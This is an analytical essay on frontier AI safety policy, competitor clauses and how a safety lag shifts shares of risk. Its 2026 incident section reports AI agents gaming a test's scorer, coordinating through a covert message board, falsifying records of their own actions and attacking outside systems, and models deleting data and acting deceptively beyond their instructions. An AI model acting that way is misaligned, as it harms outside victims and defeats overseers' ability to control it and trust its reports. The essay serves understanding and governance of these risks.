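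The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but it criticised the documents for lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who decides. All five companies already had a framework, and Zhu counted no new publishers by September. The laws have so far done more to improve existing frameworks than to persuade followers to publish their first, though by September the Commission had only just gained the power to impose fines.

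The laws could still help safety practices spread faster, because legislators took many of their requirements from the leading companies. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that company frameworks became a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European rules. A practice that Anthropic began voluntarily in 2023 is now a legal duty for some of its rivals.

#### China's content rules and open weights

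China has regulated chatbots for longer. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file any service that could influence public opinion before offering it to the Chinese public. The required tests mostly concern content, as Colville pointed out when criticizing the industry pledge. The binding rules have no threshold for help with biological weapons like those in Western frameworks, and TC260's newer guidance on loss of control is voluntary.

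These rules have still had some effect on Chinese companies' general safety practices. The institute's reviewers said the grades of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected the Chinese regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership. They also described a strategy of deferring entirely to government guidance on highly advanced AI as "complete passivity". If the reviewers are right, a requirement to test for severe dangers would probably change these companies' behaviour faster than another voluntary pledge.

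The Chinese government has been less cautious about open weights. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 encouraged open-source AI, and a year later Z.ai was able to publish GLM-5.3 despite the model's hacking ability.

Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models. Amazon could still publish Ergo's weights in December, so no general ban had taken effect by then. Such a ban might have deprived Hugging Face of the model it used to investigate the break-in, while people with copies of GLM-5.2 could have kept using them.

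### Clauses about competitors

A follower without safeguards can also weaken a leader's commitment to its own. If criminals can get the same help elsewhere, the leader's refusals still inconvenience customers but prevent less harm. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge this problem in their policies.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, which says it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions do restrain OpenAI, but the last one is easy to meet if the rival's model refuses almost nothing.

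#### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, the second version broadened this exception. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

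Anthropic had implied that it would pause if it could not keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with a modest set of measures that the company will maintain whatever its rivals do, including its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. Other measures, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model's weights, became recommendations for the whole industry.

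Anthropic explained the change as a collective-action problem. If one company paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME*, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's other reason, which Williams and Freund find persuasive, was that a company has an incentive to decide its model hasn't crossed a threshold when crossing it would trigger a pause.

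An appendix to the policy specifies when Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. The promise applies in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

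One fast follower with weak safeguards is enough to rule out both conditions under which Anthropic promises to wait. If the follower is only a few months behind, Anthropic can't claim that no competitor will soon catch up. If the follower also can't show that its model is safe, the condition about every competitor fails too. Anthropic also promises to try to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but this doesn't necessarily mean delaying a model to add the safeguard.

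Anthropic has since softened the change slightly. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions after 3.0. In the latest, from July 2026, Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations. If it justifies a release largely by arguing that rivals already impose similar risks, its board and an independent trust must approve the decision, and it must publish its comparison with those rivals.

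#### How good the excuse is

In July, the reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. They called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined frameworks across the industry, and recommended that Anthropic restore its earlier commitment. Axios notes that the institute behind the index has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns, but the change the reviewers describe is visible in Anthropic's own text.

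Williams and Freund began with a similar view but became more favourable. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would break. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they worried that companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's would copy the weaker commitments, which cost less to meet, without copying the reports.

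The argument from competition is strongest for safeguards against misuse, because an attacker needs only one model that lacks them. It is weak for alignment, because if OpenAI releases a model that deceives its users, those users suffer whether or not a rival's model is also deceptive. Anthropic argues more broadly that a careful company must stay at the frontier to have any influence. That argument could excuse either kind of risk, and outsiders have no obvious way to check whether the influence justified it.

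Companies also don't always act as their written policies would suggest. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped all mention of hacking, which had never been one of its formal risk categories. Six weeks later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability.

### Costly delays in 2026

OpenAI made the clearest sacrifice for alignment when it confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October and had described it as the state of the art in areas including software engineering and science. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

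OpenAI had good commercial reasons to be careful. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* says the company had designed the model to do more complex work without human help. A customer who leaves an agent alone for a day needs to trust its report of what it did. OpenAI also had to repair its reputation after the Hugging Face break-in. Still, neither SB 53 nor the European rules set a maximum level of deception, and a company that cared only about beating its rivals to market could have released the model with a warning. The shelved model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and cheated least of the 20 models in Gray Swan's test, so the delay was short and may have led to a real improvement.

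OpenAI had already paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks that summer, after the break-in, to isolate its systems better and strengthen its monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August under new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework after finding that Astra might have reached its critical threshold for hacking.

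Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not immediately follow with a pause of its own. It said in August that its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI still paused again in September, after further incidents. In one, an agent in training got through a gap in its internet restrictions and used public chatbot services, which exposed users' images. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, says OpenAI described this pause as a real competitive disadvantage.

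On 30 November Anthropic announced its own delay, putting off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and the security of its weights (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

These decisions are evidence against the claim that competition makes unilateral caution impossible. OpenAI and Anthropic are each other's closest rivals, and both accepted delays without a binding agreement that the other would wait. But the delays lasted weeks, and the strongest open models are months behind, so neither company risked losing its lead over the followers. A follower competing with several others at about the same level has no such lead, and in six weeks it could lose the customers who want the best open model. Z.ai's two-week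 delay of GLM-5.3 is therefore a little more impressive than its length suggests.

The leaders now say they want rules that would make longer delays commercially viable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for legislation to slow frontier development. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes shared safety standards so that cautious companies don't lose out. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate each time a model crossed a new capability threshold. But 凤凰网 reports that the proposal includes no means of enforcement. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. A regulator using it might therefore struggle to tell when a follower had reached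 the level at which a leader had to stop and prove its model safe.

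## What a safety lag implies for shares of risk

If followers catch up in capability but not in safeguards, misuse should account for a larger share of the risk from AI. How much larger depends on quantities nobody has measured well, but a calculation with invented numbers can show which of them matter most.

A source's share of risk is the expected harm from that source divided by the expected harm from all sources. Expected harm is the sum, over all possible harms, of each harm's size multiplied by its probability. If misuse accounts for 30 units of expected harm and all other sources account for 70, misuse has a 30% share of the risk.

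One source's share of risk can rise while total risk falls. Suppose misuse accounts for 30 units of risk and misalignment for 70, and a new training method then cuts misalignment to 20. The total halves, from 100 to 50, and the misuse share doubles, from 30% to 60%, even though the risk from misuse hasn't changed. A government that watched only the shares might conclude that its policy on misuse was failing.

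Expert surveys don't readily supply real values. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts, but one of its categories, AI with dangerous capabilities, combines harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and system failures. Records of actual harm are also sparse. Bengio and colleagues note that even for AI-assisted scams and blackmail, which are well documented, systematic data on how often they happen and how much damage they do remain limited.

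### A worked example for misuse

A simple formula gives the misuse harm from one developer's model:

harm = capability × harmful attempts × fraction not blocked

Capability here means the damage that one successful attempt does, compared with an attempt using the leader's model. All the numbers below are invented.

| Developer | Capability | Harmful attempts | Fraction not blocked | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
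| Leader | 1 | 100 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Follower without safeguards | 0.6 | 100 | 0.8 | 48 |
| Follower with the leader's safeguards | 0.6 | 100 | 0.05 | 3 |

The unprotected follower has the weaker model but does almost ten times as much harm as the leader. If misalignment and concentrated power account for 20 units each, and we leave out accidents for simplicity, misuse makes up 53 of 93 units, or 57%. If the follower blocked as much misuse as the leader does, misuse would make up 8 of 48 units, or 17%, and the total would fall by almost half.

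#### Which assumption matters most

Halving any of the three terms halves the follower's harm, so the terms that matter most are those whose true values could be furthest from the invented ones. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Follower's misuse harm | Misuse share of all risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 57% |
| Follower is as capable as the leader | 80 | 68% |
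| Follower's model attracts half as many attempts | 24 | 42% |
| Follower blocks as much as the leader | 3 | 17% |
| Harm grows with the fifth power of capability | 6 | 22% |
| Misalignment and concentrated power are 200 each | 48 | 12% |

Blocking matters most among the things a follower controls. The fraction of attempts it lets through can easily differ from the leader's by a factor of sixteen, whereas a lag of a few months can't produce that large a difference in capability.

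Two assumptions outside followers' control matter about as much. The first is how steeply harm rises with capability. A model that is 60% as good at writing fraudulent emails can probably do most of the damage, so the simple formula is reasonable for fraud. It is much less reasonable for a biological weapon, where one wrong step may ruin the attempt. A safety lag is therefore likely to increase ordinary crime soon after a follower's release, but catastrophic misuse only once followers' models are good enough to help with every difficult step.

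Misuse's share of the total risk also depends on the size of the other risks, so two people who agree on every jailbreak result can still disagree about the share. Someone who thinks misalignment is ten times as dangerous as the example assumes will get a small misuse share from the same facts about followers.

The values for blocking are at least plausible. Attackers with little skill got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards almost every time, while single attempts against the best-protected models succeed a few per cent of the time or less. But attackers can try again. If each of 100 attackers makes ten independent attempts and the leader blocks 95% of attempts, about 40 will succeed. The misuse share is then 71% with an unprotected follower and 62% with a well-protected one, so the follower's safeguards make much less difference. Good blocking prevents far more misuse when the company also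 notices repeated attempts and bans the account, which it can't do for downloaded copies.

#### Where attackers go

In the example, both developers face the same number of attempts, but attackers blocked by the leader can turn to the follower. If all 95 of the leader's blocked attempts move to the follower's model, total misuse harm rises from 53 to 98.6, and the misuse share rises from 57% to 71%. Each attempt that moves does 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 units of harm on average, compared with 1 unit if the leader had not blocked it. The leader's safeguards therefore prevent only about half the harm they would prevent if the follower's model were unavailable.

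Not every attacker has moved to followers' models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Some attackers may not know about the alternatives, or may want the most capable model despite its filters. Nobody can compile a similar record for downloaded models, because their developers can't see how people use them, so the number of attempts on followers' models is probably the hardest term to estimate.

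### How misalignment grows with capability

The danger from a misaligned model may rise much more steeply with capability, because to do great harm the model must be able to escape its developer's control and stay out of it. If the danger grows with the fifth power of capability, a model with 0.6 of the leader's capability poses about 8% of the danger the leader does (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). It would take about thirteen such followers to pose as much danger as the leader, so the leader's alignment work would matter far more than anyone else's.

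The follower's 8% is still a share of a growing total. If both companies keep improving and the follower stays equally far behind, the danger it poses rises along with the leader's and within months reaches the leader's current level.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes a gentler rise. Its economic model follows competing developers from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field, and assumes that three quarters of the danger lies in the second half of that range. For a developer 60% of the way along, each further step in capability then adds about 42% as much danger as an equal step at the top. This figure is not strictly comparable with the 8% above, because Gan's scale begins at an already advanced model. But the difference shows how much a follower's importance depends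 on the shape of the curve, which nobody has measured.

Alternatively, a fixed level of capability might be enough for disaster, in which case a follower's lag only delays the risk it adds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone. If each developer past the dangerous level has an independent 10% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 10% with one developer, 27% with three and 47% with six. Developers who train their models in similar ways would tend to fail together, which makes the combined risk lower than these figures, but each unaligned follower would still add a substantial chance of disaster.

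The risk that followers add depends largely on what the leader's systems can do by the time the followers reach the threshold. Gan stops counting danger at the top of the scale, assuming that a superhuman system still under control could help align its successors. A late follower would add little risk if that system could also contain other companies' badly aligned models. Otherwise, the number of followers past the threshold would matter more than how far ahead the leader was.

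### Accidents and the number of users

Accidents can happen without a hostile user or a deceptive model. The number of accidents is roughly how often people use AI multiplied by the rate of serious mistakes, so it grows as more developers are careless and more users don't check the results. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that as training becomes cheaper, more organisations can build potentially dangerous models. This makes coordination harder and raises the chance of both accidents and misuse.

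Low prices increase use as well. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, hacking tasks that both models solved every time cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 each with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same budget buys about 45 times as many tasks from DeepSeek. If both models made serious mistakes on the same share of tasks and customers spent the same amount on each model, the cheaper one would cause about 45 times as many accidents.

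It would also do 45 times as much useful work. Accidents per task are therefore a better measure of a developer's care than total accidents, although the accident share depends on the total. A follower that skips testing raises both figures.

### Concentrated power and the value of a follower

Followers reduce the risk of concentrated power by catching up, whether or not their models are safe. Gan's model includes a commercial prize that a developer is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning. The same formula gives 46% for a seven-month lead and 40% for a four-month lead, which is close to the one-third chance each developer has when all three are level.

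Those percentages depend on a value Gan fitted to a scenario, and commercial leadership is only a rough stand-in for power that nobody can restrain. A follower also does little to limit a government that controls both it and the leader. But the share of risk from concentrated power clearly falls, and it falls further if a follower's model is unsafe, because the other risks grow.

A falling share is not enough to make an unsafe follower worthwhile. In the worked example, the unprotected follower adds 48 units of misuse harm, so it lowers total harm only if it reduces the harm from concentrated power by more than 48 units, and by more still if it adds misalignment or accidents. With the leader's safeguards, it would need to reduce that harm by only 3 units. The case for having more developers is therefore much stronger if they adopt safeguards, although someone who fears concentrated power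 enough could reasonably accept even the unsafe follower.

### The time defenders gain

Defenders facing an attack with a follower's model in July have had six months longer to prepare than those facing an attack with the leader's model in January, but the example assumes that both attacks meet the same defences. Adding a fourth term to the formula, the fraction of targets that are still vulnerable, makes it possible to estimate how much the extra time helps.

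Suppose defenders repair 10% of the remaining weaknesses each month (another invented figure). After a capability lag of *C* months, the fraction of weaknesses still unrepaired is 0.9ᶜ.

| Capability lag | Targets still vulnerable | Unprotected follower's misuse harm | Misuse share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 100% | 48 | 57% |
| 4 months | 66% | 31 | 48% |
| 7 months | 48% | 23 | 41% |
| 10 months | 35% | 17 | 35% |

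Preparation helps a good deal, but it helps less as followers get faster. It is also a poor substitute for safeguards on the follower's own model. At this rate, defenders would need about 26 months to reduce the harm from the follower's model to 3 units, the level good safeguards would leave, from 48, while AISI's measured lag for hacking is four to seven months.

A leading company can give defenders more time to prepare by warning people sooner. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that society's ability to limit harm depends on the time between a leading company telling governments about a dangerous capability and irresponsible people obtaining it. If a company uses a model internally for three months before telling anyone, defenders lose three months of preparation.

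*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes three ways to use that time: discouraging dangerous uses, blocking attacks or limiting their first effects, and reducing the damage that follows. For a hospital facing hackers, these could mean police action against criminal groups, repaired software, and backups that let doctors keep working. According to the paper, some adaptation is likely to happen anyway, but adapting enough will require planning and considerable investment.

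Finding a flaw does not make a hospital safer until someone repairs the flaw and the hospital installs the repair. Fasano and colleagues judge that, despite the head start from Project Glasswing, GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do.

Tests of hacking ability don't show how well followers' models would do against prepared targets. UK AISI and CAISI note that their simulated company network has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route deliberately left for the attacker. They conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended businesses. A bank with a good security team may therefore be fairly safe from a follower's model while a small clinic is not.

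In biology, defenders have less to gain from extra time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* warns that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker, even when the defender has a better model. If so, almost all targets stay vulnerable for years, and a follower without safeguards is nearly as dangerous if it arrives late as if it arrives early.

### The incidents of 2026

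The two companies with the highest scores for safety practices, OpenAI and Anthropic, were also the source of many of the best-documented failures of 2026, which needs explaining if those practices work.

#### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The largest incident was the July attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how it began. On 8 July OpenAI started a hacking test that launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. While looking for a way to cheat, they found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software.

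About 1,200 agents used this message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the codes that counted as correct answers. They believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, so they did not simply submit them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never added that check.

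The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

#### Claude models in outside systems

Anthropic found four incidents across seven runs of its own hacking tests. Each prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. The models ran without their usual hacking safeguards, as is normal in such tests.

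| Model | What it did | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | 4 |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real | 1 |
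| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task | 1 |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate case at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

These incidents are hard to assign to a single source of risk. The open connection was an accident, but a well-aligned model would not have used it to attack strangers. In July Anthropic described its first three cases as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had shown bias in interpreting evidence, dismissing signs that their surroundings were real. The same events would therefore have counted mostly as accidents in July but as misalignment, for the most part, in September.

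#### Worse safety, greater capability or fuller disclosure

The incidents are evidence of poor alignment at the leading companies. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not led it to expect misconduct this serious. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. Better training may explain the difference, although the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated.

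The incidents are weaker evidence about the safeguards that customers encounter, because the companies had switched those safeguards off. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

Greater capability must be part of the explanation, since the Claude runs lasted 10 to 34 hours and a weaker model might have got stuck. On the institutes' simulated network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Yet Kimi K3 also broke out of a test environment, so followers' models are capable enough to cause such incidents.

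The leaders also run far more tests and search the records more thoroughly. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and six of the seven harmful runs came from that set, about one per 23,500 transcripts. If a follower's models behaved just as badly but it examined only 1,000 similar transcripts, it would have about a 4% chance of finding a case. Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

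Disclosure followed a similar pattern. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the first Claude cases and encouraged other companies to search their own records. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) indicates that outside researchers revealed Kimi K3's escape. If nobody outside Moonshot had looked, the company's public record on this point might have been cleaner than Anthropic's.

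Even the leaders disclosed only partially. OpenAI chose which dates METR could investigate, and those dates excluded a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters in late August. METR admits that while editing its findings, it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

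Counts of public incidents are a poor way to rank developers by safety. But the incidents are evidence against any estimate that assigns most misalignment risk to followers because they have adopted fewer safety practices. The leaders have the most capable models and run the most copies of them, and their alignment training has not prevented serious misconduct by those models.

### Whether better safety methods could put reckless developers ahead

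The argument so far assumes that more safety work is good wherever it happens. One objection is that new safety methods could backfire if only cautious developers adopt them. Extra tests and retraining take time, so a reckless developer that skips them could pull ahead, attract more investment, and use its better models to speed up its own research. The most capable developer would then be less careful than if nobody had invented the methods.

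Suppose the cautious leader and the reckless follower in the worked example swap places. The cautious company's misuse harm falls from 5 to 0.6 × 100 × 0.05 = 3, while the reckless company's rises from 48 to 1 × 100 × 0.8 = 80. Total misuse harm rises from 53 to 83. If the danger from misalignment rises steeply with capability, the swap increases misalignment harm even more, because the company that does the least alignment work now has the most dangerous model.

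Anthropic uses a version of this argument to explain why it won't promise to pause even if its rivals continue, but its policy says the situation "has not yet arisen". According to Semafor, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. They are well placed to know the pressures, but they also benefit if people believe this claim.

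Gan's model has a more hopeful result, in which a company that slows down alone still lowers the risk of catastrophe. Each of the model's three developers chooses what share of its computing to use for making models more capable, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. In the main scenario, each uses half, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one developer almost stops this research, its rivals cut their share to 35% and the risk falls to 57%. If a rule held all three to the same near-stop, the risk would fall to 6%, so one developer acting alone achieves only about 27% of the reduction that the rule would.

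The 75% comes from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and isn't an estimate of the real danger. More importantly, the developers in Gan's model all devote the same share of their computing to safety, so a company that slows down leaves the lead to rivals as careful as itself. The model therefore can't show what happens when a reckless rival takes the lead.

Safety methods that everyone adopts can also lose part of their benefit if developers respond by speeding up. In Gan's scenario, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same pace. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, finds that this kind of response can cancel the entire benefit when competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies.

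#### Whether falling behind makes developers reckless

The argument is stronger if followers take risks because they are behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether they do by pairing people in a simple game. In each round, players chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved them forward one step, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied.

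The researchers had predicted that players would choose more safely when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 players. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if they were behind in the race or if their opponent had just chosen it. The effect of the opponent's choice was clear in every version of the analysis, but the effect of race position was statistically significant in one version but not another. Since the researchers had not predicted either effect, both need to be tested in a new study.

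The game also left out much of what makes the real problem difficult. For example, an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, whereas a company that releases a dangerous model endangers everyone. Still, the result somewhat supports the worry that one developer's carelessness spreads to its rivals.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that a close follower can be more dangerous than one that has caught up. In its analysis, when competitors are very hostile and the follower is just behind the leader, the follower cuts corners on safety to gamble for an advantage. In that case, the shared risk falls if the follower catches up. When the rivalry is milder or the follower is weaker, the follower does not use the risky technology until it has caught up. The analysis concerns states, but companies only months behind a leader may face a similar temptation.

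#### How much time safety costs

Whether selective adoption backfires depends largely on how long each practice delays new models. Anthropic's newer filters add about 1% to computing costs, so they couldn't plausibly make it lose the lead. The delays that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted in 2026 were also too short to let the followers overtake them. But if a practice delayed every new model by six months, a follower four months behind could take the lead.

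The danger also disappears if reckless developers have to adopt the same practice. In Gan's scenario, raising the share of computing that every developer devotes to safety from 5% to 25% cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, even though all three developers then race faster. Binding rules would therefore help most with the slowest and most expensive practices, since a cautious company can adopt a cheap filter without waiting for anyone.
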